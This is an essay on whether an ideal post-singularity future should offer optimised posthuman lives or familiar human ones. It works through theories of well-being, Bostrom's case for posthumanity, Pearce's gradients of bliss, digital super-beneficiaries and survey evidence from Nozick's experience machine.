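# Optimised or Familiar: What Kind of Life an Ideal Post-Singularity Future Should Offer

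## What is being chosen: optimised and familiar lives

The debate over the ideal post-singularity future is about what kind of life people should hope for once technology can reshape minds, bodies and surroundings at will. One answer is the optimised life, which is designed to contain as much value as possible, however unlike present human life it becomes. The rival answer is the familiar life, which consists of recognisable human goods such as family, friendship, work, play and place, without the great evils that now accompany them.

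The question assumes a singularity, a period of very rapid technological change, which writers on the subject usually expect to follow from machines smarter than humans. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the core idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at every such activity could design a better machine still, and so on. Chalmers calls this an intelligence explosion and distinguishes it from a speed explosion, in which computers run faster and faster. The question also assumes technological maturity, the condition in which nearly every physically possible technology is available. Both assumptions are hypothetical, so someone who doubts them can still ask which life would be worth wanting if they came true.

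### One person, four lives

Teresa, a hypothetical woman of forty-four, drives a bus in Leeds. She has two teenage children and a sister she quarrels with, and she sings alto in a choir on Thursdays.

In the mildest version of her future, she keeps all of this, and disease and poverty disappear. Holden Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* builds a range of utopias from a similar starting point, the world exactly as it is but without cancer. It then also removes other diseases, hunger, non-consensual violence, racism and sexism. Such a world is hard to object to but, as Karnofsky admits, also hard to be thrilled by.

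If Teresa had several centuries of good health, nearly everything about how her life is arranged would change. She would outlast her bus route and probably her profession. She could take up the cello at 150 and play it well by 170. For most of her life, her children would in effect be her contemporaries. Friendship, work, play and place would all remain part of her life, but in proportions that nobody has yet experienced.

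The next change is to Teresa's mind. She hears harmonies across a wider range than any human ear can, senses magnetic fields as directly as she now sees colour, remembers every rehearsal she ever attended, and feels emotions for which no language has a word. She is now a posthuman, the usual term for a being whose health span, cognition or emotional range far exceeds what any present human can reach. Several centuries of health would already have qualified her, so "posthuman" and "optimised" do not mean the same thing. According to Nick Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values*, humans may be no more able to understand her philosophies and ambitions than chimpanzees are to understand human ones.

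In the final case, a designer works out what has value and builds whatever mind contains the most of it, rather than improving Teresa. The designer keeps music or family only if they help. If pleasure is the only value, the result might be hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resource. Karnofsky puts something similar at the radical end of his range, a world where everyone is in maximum pleasure at all times, perhaps through one nice moment repeated for ever, with no memory of the past to make it boring. He includes it to mark the end of the scale and expects few readers to want it.

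The two ideals differ more in where the design begins than in how much technology they use. A defender of the familiar life starts with goods that people already have and removes harms, while a defender of the optimised life starts with an account of value and works out what kind of mind would fit it. Karnofsky places two worlds between these ideals. In the first, everybody has guaranteed health and comfort, and people compete to make art and games far more ambitious than today's, but they still feel jealousy and career disappointment. The second is the same world after meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone much calmer. He thinks the calmer world already feels a little duller and stranger, even though most of what it has lost is suffering. For Teresa, longer health probably fits inside the familiar ideal, and the dispute starts with new senses and emotions.

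### Three questions that run together

Which life is best for Teresa, which future makes the world best, and what anyone may impose on her are three separate questions. People who argue about ideal futures often answer one and assume they have answered all three.

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. The value of a world might include such beauty, or fairness, or the number of lives in it. Welfarists hold that only well-being ultimately matters, but even they must count everyone's well-being and not only Teresa's. If the resources that support her familiar life could sustain a thousand blissful minds, her present life might be the best one for her, yet a world without it might be better overall. *Stratified Utopia*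 finds the same tension within a single person, who wants to party at weekends and raise children but also wants total well-being to be maximised, which would rule out those parties.

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that there is only one question here. When someone calls a pleasure "good for me", Moore thought, she can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that she has it. If he was right, Teresa's good is just part of the world's good, and she would have no special complaint if a greater good elsewhere replaced it. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that Moore assumed what he set out to prove, namely that "good" alone is enough for every evaluative judgement. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025. The distinction between "good" and "good for someone" seems worth keeping when choosing between futures, because without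 it nobody can state the objection of a person who is about to be replaced by something better.

Whether a life would be better for someone is a separate question from whether others may impose it on her. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could be certain that Teresa would be better off with an enhanced mind and still hold that nobody may alter her brain without her permission. On some readings, John Stuart Mill held a similar position. Karnofsky's favourite among his own utopias relies on the same separation. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to Karnofsky's four worlds, and picks a door and a rule for reconsidering her choice. One such rule lets her return at any time by silently reciting a pass code. Another makes her forget that the other doors exist and wake up in the waiting room ten years later.

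A ban on paternalism protects people who already exist, such as Teresa, fairly well, but it does much less for those who don't exist yet. Nobody can ask a future mind whether it would prefer to be Teresa's recognisably human grandchild or something built for bliss, so whoever makes it has to decide for it. The ban therefore doesn't settle what most of the far future should be like.

### What could make a life good for the person who lives it

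In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted accounts of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Most philosophers still use his scheme, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader one. The three families rarely conflict in ordinary life, since people mostly want what is worth having and enjoy getting it. A technology that could edit desires and enjoyment separately would make them conflict.

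Hedonists hold that well-being consists only of the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, only a pleasure's intensity and duration matter. If an eighty-year human life contains *H* units of net pleasure, and a barely sentient oyster enjoys *e* units a year, then an oyster that lives longer than *H*/*e* years has the better life, however small *e* is. Some hedonists accept this. Many people say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length, and Mill tried to accommodate this preference by also counting a pleasure's quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. The standard objection is that if something other than pleasantness makes a pleasure higher, Mill is no longer a hedonist.

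For a hedonist, Teresa's children and choir benefit her only through how they make her feel. If a redesigned mind would feel better, its life would be better, and the theory sets no limit on such redesign. The argument for hedonium also has to move from what is best for someone to what makes the world best, but hedonists who are also welfarists can easily do this. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would supply any experience a person liked without the reality behind it.

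Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Counting only her present desires would give too much weight to a passing rage, so most versions look at the whole life. Parfit showed a problem with simply adding up satisfied desires over a life. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire for itself every morning, which a free and unlimited supply then satisfies. The addict is doing well if we just add up her satisfied desires. A more careful version gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and most people want a life without addiction. But this version has trouble with a monk raised in a monastery from early childhood. He turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either, though he might well have been happier as a gardener. Cases like his lead desire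 theorists towards informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

Desire-satisfaction theories seem to support Teresa's present life, since she wants her children, her choir and her sister. Their implications for an optimised life are stranger, because anyone who can rewrite desires can install ones that are easy to satisfy. If satisfaction is all that counts, a mind that wanted above all else for seven to be a prime number would have a nearly perfect life. One repair counts only desires that exist, or have existed, in every outcome under consideration, which excludes the implanted ones. Awkwardly, the theorist must then tell Teresa before an operation to change her desires that it would be bad for her, and may have to tell her afterwards that it was for the best.

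The monk's case is the most relevant to the choice between the two ideals, because Teresa's attachment to the life she knows may be like his attachment to the monastery. But he could find out what the garden is like by spending a week there, whereas no amount of information would acquaint her with an emotion that her brain cannot produce. And on the informed-desire view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only desires that she actually has can make her better off, so giving her now what she would want only if she knew more does not benefit her.

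Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Their lists usually include loving relationships, achievement, knowledge, aesthetic appreciation and happiness, and some add autonomy. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, say these things are good because they perfect human nature. Other list theorists see no need for a common explanation.

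I think these theories also leave room for the optimised life, although such a list reads almost like a description of the familiar one. Knowledge and the appreciation of beauty have no obvious limit at the human level, and an enhanced Teresa could have more of both.

A list theorist can reject trading everything else for pleasure, since a mind with boundless bliss and no friends would still lack something. Perfectionism fits the familiar life more closely, because a standard based on human nature does not clearly apply to a mind without a human nature. A defender of the optimised life can reply that a new nature would bring its own perfections. That reply depends on whether a single account of well-being covers every being whose life can go well or badly, as invariabilists believe. Variabilists allow one account for humans and another for non-humans, and if they are right, Teresa's life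 and the designed mind's life may not belong on the same scale.

The main objection to list theories is that they can count something as good for a person who is alienated from it. A committed hermit, for example, gains little from friends who interrupt his solitude. Hybrid theorists respond that the listed goods benefit a person only when she also wants or enjoys them. Designers of minds could easily meet that condition by building in a taste for whatever is on the list. The hybrid view is therefore fairly favourable to the optimised life, provided that its friendships and achievements are real.

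### Why described utopias put readers off

Comparing these lives requires picturing them, and the pictures tend to be either too modest or too vague. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides visions of utopia into concrete and sublime. Concrete utopias are specific and human in scale. In some, people hold property in common, and in others they live much as they do now but without the problems. Carlsmith worries that these visions are too small, like the hopes of an ape who looks forward to becoming human because humans have so many bananas. Sublime utopias stress how far the best future would exceed present understanding, a claim Carlsmith supports by extrapolating from life's best moments, but they can lose all content. Eternal union with God, beyond the grasp of any finite mind, leaves most people unmoved, whereas a heaven where angels sing and families reunite is specific enough to want or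 dislike.

The distinction between sublime and concrete applies to how a life is described, and it does not match the two ideals exactly. An optimised life would be concrete to the person living it, but its defenders today mostly have to describe it in sublime terms. Defenders of the familiar life can use everyday examples, such as a kitchen table.

Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that detailed utopias repel readers because they sound dull, homogeneous or alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which give people meaning and help them form many of their friendships. They sound homogeneous because a writer can portray only a few ways of living, and any one of them starts to feel totalitarian when the reader imagines everybody living that way. They sound alien because readers notice the absence of things they value in their present lives but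 cannot easily name. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community with a four-hour working day and ample time for music, chess and tennis. Each feature sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky finds himself picturing fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people online. No full description of a utopia averaged as much as 4 on a 5-point scale, whereas single properties such as "no one goes hungry" scored 4.5 or more. The survey was informal, and he chose or wrote the descriptions himself, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between single properties and whole worlds is still suggestive. The best-scoring description focused on freedom and left daily life mostly open. This avoids the three problems but, like Carlsmith's sublime utopias, gives readers very little to picture.

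Karnofsky concludes that utopias sound homogeneous, alien and dull because of how they are described, not because of what they would be like. He seems right about homogeneity, since a real future could hold billions of lives, far more than any writer could describe. He is partly right about alienness. Today's world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago, so a bad first impression is weak evidence against a future. But if people cannot name everything they value, a designer who starts from scratch can leave some of it out without anyone noticing in time. Dullness is the hardest to blame on bad description. If people need difficulty, a world without it would lack something however well it was described. Much of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about that possibility.

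## The case for experience beyond the human range

If the best parts of a future were experiences that no human brain can have, any description of that future would fall short. Bostrom (2008) makes this part of his case in *Letter from Utopia*. The letter is written in the voice of the reader's possible future self, who asks her to remember a moment of bliss, such as a conversation on a terrace or a melody that moved her. The future self tells her that this moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media* (2010) reprints an older version that describes the gap as a difference in height. If eight kilometres separate the bottom of human life from its peak, the future self lives a million light years up.

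The letter is persuasion, but there is an argument behind it, and Bostrom defends most of that argument in an academic essay, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). It has three premises:

1. Some possible experiences are far better than any human one.
2. People can have reason to seek those experiences although they cannot imagine them.
3. Nothing of comparable weight need be lost along the way.

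If all this is true, Teresa, the bus driver from Leeds, has strong reason to want more than her present life with its problems fixed. Bostrom himself concludes only that, for most people, there is some posthuman life that could be very good for them. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society.

### Are much better experiences possible?

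Bostrom argues that posthuman capacities would open up enormously more ways of living than present human capacities do, because they would allow more thoughts, more kinds of music and more emotions. He asks why anyone should suppose that the ways of living open to humans now already include all the best ones. He likens humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, lakes and a sea. The tribe has explored none of it, but could reasonably guess that some of it is valuable.

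This argument supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Suppose posthumans can still do everything humans can, so that *H* lies inside *P*. Then the best life in *P* is at least as good as the best life in *H*, because *P* includes every life in *H*, but it may not be far better. The same reasoning shows that the worst life in *P* is at least as bad as the worst in *H*, so the size of the space is as much a reason for fear as for hope. This matters less for Bostrom, who only needs some very good lives to exist and people to be able to aim at them, than for people who have to choose among the lives in *P* without knowing which are good.

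The better evidence concerns the direction in which experience could improve. Carlsmith points out that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most. None of these figures is near a physical limit. Small changes in brain chemistry already separate a person's dullest afternoon from the best hour of her life, and changes in brain size and wiring separate ants from mice and monkeys from humans. Carlsmith infers that a patient, careful effort could go much further in whatever direction the best human moments lie. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, because even if strange new states are physically possible, people's values may be too narrow for them to care about such states.

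Gifted musicians seem to Bostrom at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, even leaving aside money and fame. He imagines people in lifelong solitary confinement with books, instruments and paints, and predicts that those who already have a talent would work at it at least as hard as the others. If extra ability remains rewarding all the way up the human range, it would be odd for the rewards to stop exactly where the range does. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that talented people may have become talented because they wanted it so badly.

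His evidence is stronger for extending healthy life. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which about 41% would not give up any time in their current state for a shorter life in excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Most people who have experienced old age want more of it. But more years of human life are not an experience beyond the human range, so this stronger evidence supports only the least radical part of his case.

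Some people doubt that alien experience would have any value. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Nobody would care which way it pointed, and the author sees little more to care about in a machine that gets its reward by making paperclips. The essay concludes that other minds' experiences matter to the extent that they resemble human ones. One commenter replied that a species without humour or love could dismiss our humour and love on the same grounds, and would be mistaken. The author denied that anyone could show such a species to be mistaken. The switch example is a good warning against treating any satisfied goal as happiness. But a switch feels nothing, and Bostrom is talking about minds that feel a great deal, so the example gives no reason to discount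 a feeling just because it is unfamiliar.

### Pleasure, richness and efficiency

A life could be optimised for at least three things. One is intensity, or how good each moment feels. Another is richness, or how much a mind can perceive, understand and feel, and how well it can connect these things. A third is efficiency, or the amount of value per unit of matter or energy.

The letter's narrator promises experience that is both intense and rich. The narrator sprinkles pleasure in the tea, has read every human library, and forms ideas that depend on all that reading. But a mind could have intensity without richness, or the reverse. One redesigned mind might feel ecstasy while staring at a blank wall, while another might follow forty independent voices in a piece of choral music and merely like it. A hedonist would prefer the first experience, though many objective-list theorists would prefer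 the second.

Efficiency is a different sort of goal because nobody experiences it. If Teresa's bliss took a tenth of the energy, it would feel the same to her, and the only difference would be that others could have some too. The case for efficiency therefore needs a further premise, that adding good lives makes the world better. Bostrom's posthuman essay does not rely on that premise, so Teresa could accept the whole essay and still see no point in creating vast numbers of blissful lives.

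Hedonium would keep little of a person. Suppose an engineer starts from Teresa's brain and optimises it solely to produce pleasure efficiently. The circuits she uses to steer a bus consume energy and produce little pleasure, so the engineer removes them. Her memories of her sister go too, unless they are the most efficient way of producing a good feeling. The result has no friends, plans or knowledge of where it is. It consists only of whatever physical process generates pleasure, repeated as often as the available matter allows.

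### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce also wants to end suffering, but he wants to keep minds that can think and act. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expects parents to choose embryos with higher hedonic set-points, the levels to which people's moods return after good or bad events. Later, adults would edit their own genes. Eventually, unpleasant experience would become physically impossible because the molecules that produce it would be gone.

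The obvious worry is that pain is useful. It makes people pull their hands off hot stoves, and milder discontent makes them fix leaking roofs. Pearce himself describes how complicated the biology can be. Mice with extra copies of a receptor gene learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who had the same edit might want a second one, to a gene that controls pain sensitivity, and each further edit would add interactions to consider.

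Pearce's answer is to keep the information and drop the misery. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, trace the proposal to his work of 1995, where he suggested that biological minds could run on "gradients of bliss" in place of the full span from pain to pleasure. A toy calculation shows how that would work. Let *v* stand for how an event feels to Teresa now, from −10 for a bad burn to +10 for the best concert of her life, and let a redesign turn each *v* into

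*f*(*v*) = 15 + *v*/2.

The burn now feels like +10 and the concert like +20. Everything is pleasant, but every event keeps its rank, so she still has a reason to take her hand off the stove. Under uniform hedonium, *f*(*v*) = 20 for every *v*, so the burn and the concert feel the same and she learns nothing about either from her feelings.

Keeping the order may not be enough. The formula halves the difference between any two events, and a drop from superb to excellent might not grab attention the way agony does. Using *f*(*v*) = *v* + 20 would preserve the differences, but the concert would then have to feel like +30, three times the top of the old scale. So a designer must either make minds more responsive to small differences or find pleasures well beyond the human maximum. Bostrom thinks humans may have a ceiling above which they become manic and stop engaging properly with the world,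 though he suggests that a differently built mind might find the same experience merely "spicy". Even the letter from Utopia warns that all emotions have a function and that fools will build fools' paradises.

A mind on gradients also gives up some pleasure. In the first formula, its average falls below 20 if anything less than the best ever happens, whereas hedonium stays at 20 all the time. Someone who wants only the greatest total of pleasure must accept that loss to have minds that can still look after themselves. Other people will find that accepting it lets them keep nearly everything they care about. Teresa could have a gradient-based mind and keep her choir, her children and even her quarrels, if the quarrels became delightful too, though less so than the rest of her week. Pearce's proposal is therefore hard to place between the two ideals. It leads to an optimised life if new senses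 and emotions are added, but otherwise looks more like the familiar life with much more pleasure in it.

### How digital minds could get more well-being from less

Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. They list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify, assuming that suitably designed software could be conscious. Pearce thinks that digital computers experience nothing. If he is right, digital minds could not qualify in any of the ways that depend on pleasure.

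Three of the routes concern cost and speed. First, a digital mind is software, so people can copy it as fast as they can supply hardware. Second, it needs no food or housing, and its computer will probably come to cost far less than a human body does. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of life instead of one. Third, a digital mind might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a human, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. But doubling the speed takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at first, so speed mostly lets a single mind use more resources and doesn't greatly change how much life each unit of hardware supports.

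*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a good objection to this part of the list. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual who gains more than any human could, but fast copying shows only that digital minds might outnumber us. A billion ordinary lives contain a lot of well-being, but none of the people living them is a super-beneficiary. Copying and low living costs are also no argument for experience beyond the human range, because they would work just as well for minds exactly like Teresa's, and a defender of the familiar life could use them to have many more familiar lives.

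The arguments from pleasure support unfamiliar experience. Humans evolved to feel pleasure sparingly, and boredom and tolerance reduce it further, but a designer could remove these limits. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think that pleasure could be far more intense. An animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring in seconds, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain that quickly. If the strength of a feeling tracks how urgently an animal needs to act, natural selection would have made the worst pains much stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer would not be bound by this asymmetry and might build pleasures as rewarding as torture is awful. This explains why humans lack such pleasures, but it doesn't show that any physical system can have them. Still, it depends less on imagining far better experiences than any other argument for them does.

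On desire theories, minds with easily satisfied desires would qualify too, such as one that wants only that someone press a certain red button once. Creating extremely strong desires is harder to make sense of. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function *u*, but *au* + *b* describes the same choices for any positive *a*, so multiplying *u* by a thousand doesn't represent a stronger desire. To say that one mind wants something a thousand times more than another does, we need a further standard that applies to both.

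On objective-list theories, a digital mind could have more of nearly everything on the list. Shulman and Bostrom break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, and suppose that digital minds could sustain more and deeper friendships for much longer than humans can. They imagine "super-achievers" who pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing interest.

The last route is to change the size of the mind. Suppose a mind of size *s* has well-being proportional to *s*ᵃ and needs resources proportional to *s*ᵇ. Fixed resources then support a number of minds proportional to 1/*s*ᵇ, so total well-being is proportional to *s*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. This total is highest with a huge number of tiny minds if *a* is smaller than *b*, and with a few giant ones if *a* is larger. Human-sized minds are best only if these scaling relationships happen to change at just that size. Shulman and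 Bostrom find this a somewhat unlikely coincidence, though they grant that it would be less surprising if well-being is tied to human nature. Even then, human brains would probably not be the best design, since much of the cortex handles detailed vision and blind people seem no less aware than sighted people.

It seems likely, then, that something could turn resources into well-being better than humans do, whichever of the usual theories of well-being is right. It might be a tiny blissful being, a contented being that loves red buttons, or an enormous mind with thousands of friends. A person who would gladly hand over the future to one of these might be appalled by the others.

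### What the change might cost

A person can take up a better life without being better off. Bostrom's example is Joe Bloggs, who admits that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life. If Bloggs turned into Haydn, his memories, aims and character would all disappear, and he might well have gained nothing. Enhancement need not erase these things, and Bostrom thinks the case for it is strongest if the change is gradual, the person freely chooses each step, she keeps her memories and many of her relationships, and her new abilities leave room for using the old ones.

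Bostrom also gives Bloggs a wife, who wants above all that her husband not become posthuman. If Mr Bloggs's deepest commitment is to her, the change might be bad for him on balance. Bostrom treats this as a special case, since most people have made no promise that a posthuman couldn't keep. But people can lose a relationship without breaking a promise. Early in Bostrom's sketch of enhancement, the reader stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and finds new friends for more significant conversations. Bostrom says the reader's life has improved by any reasonable criteria, but he doesn't consider what happened to the old friends. If Teresa's sister wants no enhancement and Teresa comes to find her slow, both will feel the loss.

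Another objection is that becoming a different kind of being would not benefit a human, just as becoming a rhododendron would not benefit a clover, because what is good for something depends on what it is. Bostrom replies that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend partly on what they care about. He adds that humans need sleep, but that is no reason to refuse to become a creature that doesn't. This seems right about sleep, which most people value mainly for what it does for them, but much less obviously right about raising children, which many people value for itself.

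Bostrom expects a posthuman to go on enjoying simple art, as a lover of Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. He also assumes a whole society of posthumans, so that nobody has to be the only one. On that assumption, it is fairly plausible that longer health and a few added senses would bring no comparable loss. For larger changes, the loss depends heavily on who else makes them.

### Can people judge a life they cannot imagine?

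In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by the preferences of people who know both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is superior in quality. A pig's opinion about whether its life is better than a human's would not count, because the pig knows only its own life.

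Teresa, like the pig, knows only her own kind of life. A posthuman who had once been human would know both lives, and her verdict should count for more than Teresa's. Bostrom relies on the same idea when he gives weight to the wishes of the very old. He also thinks we may all be like children who wonder why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. A child can't imagine it, yet has good reason to keep the capacity for it.

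However, Mill's test works only if the judge still knows both kinds of pleasure. Mill thought some people abandon higher pleasures for lower ones because the capacity for nobler feelings is delicate and dies without use. The capacity for simple pleasures might die in the same way. Suppose the enhanced Teresa can no longer stand her Thursday choir because she hears every small error of pitch. She remembers that she used to love it, but she can't love it now, and her low opinion of it may reflect the change in her hearing more than the quality of the choir.

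The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what something is like when they could not have found out any other way, and some also change what they care about most. Having a first child often does both. A standard way to choose rationally is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If Teresa has no idea what a posthuman emotion would feel like to her, she has no value to put into the sum, even if she knows the probabilities. Paul's best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. Paul suggests that such choices may come down to whether someone wants to discover what the new life is like.

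Paul's argument is strongest against people who try to choose by imagining themselves afterwards, but people can also learn that something is good without knowing what it is like. Someone born without a sense of smell can reasonably accept a cure because other people enjoy coffee. Paul would answer, correctly, that the patient can't learn from other people's reports what smell would be like for her, but patients make other medical decisions on that kind of evidence. No such reports exist yet for posthuman experiences. If Pearce is right that engineers could control how pleasant any new state feels, they could promise Teresa that it would be pleasant, but not that it would be worth what she gave up.

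One could instead ask what Teresa would want if she knew and understood much more. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that the answer settles what she should value now. Carlsmith calls this view "idealizing subjectivism", and it had been something like his own best guess about ethics. Suppose the idealising process turns him into a vast being, "galaxy Joe", whose favourite world the present Joe can't make sense of at all. The present Joe can create either that world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The puppies look like a fairly safe choice, because he can see for himself what is good about them.

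If he trusts galaxy Joe because he would have approved of every step that led there, he gives his views about how to reflect more authority than his views about what is good, and it is hard to see why they should have it. Different procedures may also produce different galaxy Joes who favour different worlds. *On the limits of idealized values* lists this indeterminacy among the view's problems, together with circularity and a kind of passivity. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever aim to copy the selves they would become and have to decide, often now, who to be. These problems mean that "your ideal self would choose it" can't settle the argument, though they don't show that the puppies are better. This matters especially when someone is choosing a world to create and may never be able to check the choice.

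### Is the transformed person's approval evidence?

Suppose Teresa goes ahead and afterwards says she would never go back. A sceptic will say this is unsurprising, because the people who rebuilt her brain also rebuilt the part that forms her opinions. Parfit's addict, who gets a free supply of his drug every morning, might say much the same as Teresa.

The best reply is that every experience worth having changes the person who judges it. Adults who are glad to have grown up are glad with adult brains, and someone who learns to love string quartets judges them with newly trained ears. If that disqualified their verdicts, nobody could ever learn that anything was good. What matters is how the approval came about, and probability gives a way to put this. Let *A* be Teresa's approval and *B* the claim that her new life really is better. Her approval supports *B* to the extent that the ratio

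*P*(*A* given *B*) / *P*(*A* given not-*B*)

is greater than one. If the engineers built in contentment, she would approve whether or not her life had improved, both probabilities would be close to one, and her approval would tell us almost nothing. If they gave her a magnetic sense and left her standards alone, she might easily have hated it. The fact that she doesn't is then real evidence.

Bostrom's comparison with paralysis shows why such evidence needs careful reading. Many able-bodied people think they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Bostrom takes the people who have become paraplegic to be the better judges, and on whether their lives are worth living they surely are. However, their testimony, which partly reflects how well people adapt, doesn't show that their lives are better than before, and the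 case for becoming posthuman requires evidence that the new life would be better than the old one.

Making the change gradual and reversible would help a great deal. The letter says it need not be sudden and can be as slow as growing up. Teresa could try a new sense for a year, have it removed, and judge it by her old standards while she still remembered it. Other volunteers could do the same, and it would be reassuring if some of them disliked it, because unanimous approval would look suspicious. This test gets weaker as the changes add up. After a hundred of them, each approved by the person the previous one had produced, nobody may be left who can compare the last life with the first. Teresa could still stop at any point, which someone who made all the changes at once could not do.

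A mind built from scratch has no earlier standards by which to judge its life. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a new mind's preferences so precisely that its makers can be sure of its consent. Either way, consent that the makers could count on in advance is not evidence that they chose well. Hedonium can't compare its life with an earlier one, because it remembers no other life, and it may have no opinions about the one it has.

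## Whether reality matters, and what people say they would choose

Teresa's approval of a new life would mean less if most of that life were not really happening. The usual thought experiment for judging how much less is Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974. In the version he published in 1989, the machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. They enter for the rest of their lives and forget that they entered, so the thought of the machine never spoils the pleasure. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after the others. Nozick asks readers to compare the machine with an average life, not with a life of torture.

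Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he used the refusal to argue about well-being:

1. If only experiences matter to how well a person's life goes, a life in the machine is better for her than an average real life.
2. A life in the machine is not better for her.
3. So something besides experience matters to how well her life goes.

The argument usually targets hedonism, but it works equally well against any theory on which only mental states count, such as the theory that a person does well as long as she believes she is getting what she wants. Ordinary desire theories seem to avoid this objection, because most people want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that desire. But their defenders then have to say that the machine is good for the minority who would like to enter it.

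The second premise rests on the fact that most people refuse, which doesn't prove it. Most people value wealth too, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't necessarily mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine* therefore presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable for its own sake. This inference fails if something else explains the refusals better, and since about 2010 several philosophers have run experiments to test whether something does.

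### Which futures the argument touches

In Nozick's machine a person is alone, deceived about where she is, and living out a script. An optimised future could have all of these features or none. If a designer gives every mind a private paradise full of convincing characters who feel nothing, Nozick's argument applies in full. It doesn't apply to a posthuman Teresa who sings with real people, however ecstatic she feels. Nor does it count against Pearce's gradients of bliss, since a mind can feel wonderful without being deceived.

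Hedonium may have no beliefs, in which case nobody is deceiving it. But the main reason for making hedonium is hedonism, and if Nozick's argument works, hedonism is false.

Digital minds would probably spend much of their time in virtual surroundings, so the argument about their lives depends on whether such surroundings count as real. Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that they can. He holds that a virtual table is a digital object, a pattern of computation that exists and has effects, so a person who sees one is not hallucinating. Nozick had complained that people in the experience machine don't really do anything, don't really become brave or kind, and never meet anything deeper than what humans have made. Chalmers replies that users of an ordinary virtual world act and have characters, since they make their own choices and deal with other real people. He answers the last complaint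 by noting that people live good lives in cities, where most of their surroundings were built by humans.

This seems right about a virtual world that people share and know to be virtual. If Teresa moves to a virtual Leeds with her children and her sister, their quarrels there are real. It helps much less with a private machine that supplies a simulated sister, because the virtual furniture can be real without the simulated sister being Teresa's actual sister. Either the simulated sister feels nothing and Teresa is quarrelling with nobody, or she feels something and is a new person, while the actual sister is still in Leeds and no longer hears from Teresa.

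### Joining the machine and leaving it

Nozick guessed correctly that most people would say they'd choose reality. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later used a shorter version, 71% chose reality.

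In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine question. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. He divided them into groups of 24, which differed in what they were told about their real life outside. 87% preferred to stay when that life was in a maximum-security prison, 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 46% when he said nothing about it. In a further version, he told people that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59% preferred to stay.

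People refuse to enter Nozick's machine, but many who imagine already being inside want to stay. If people refused simply because they valued reality, most of those inside should want to leave. De Brigard attributes both choices to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to remain as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends this explanation, adds risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

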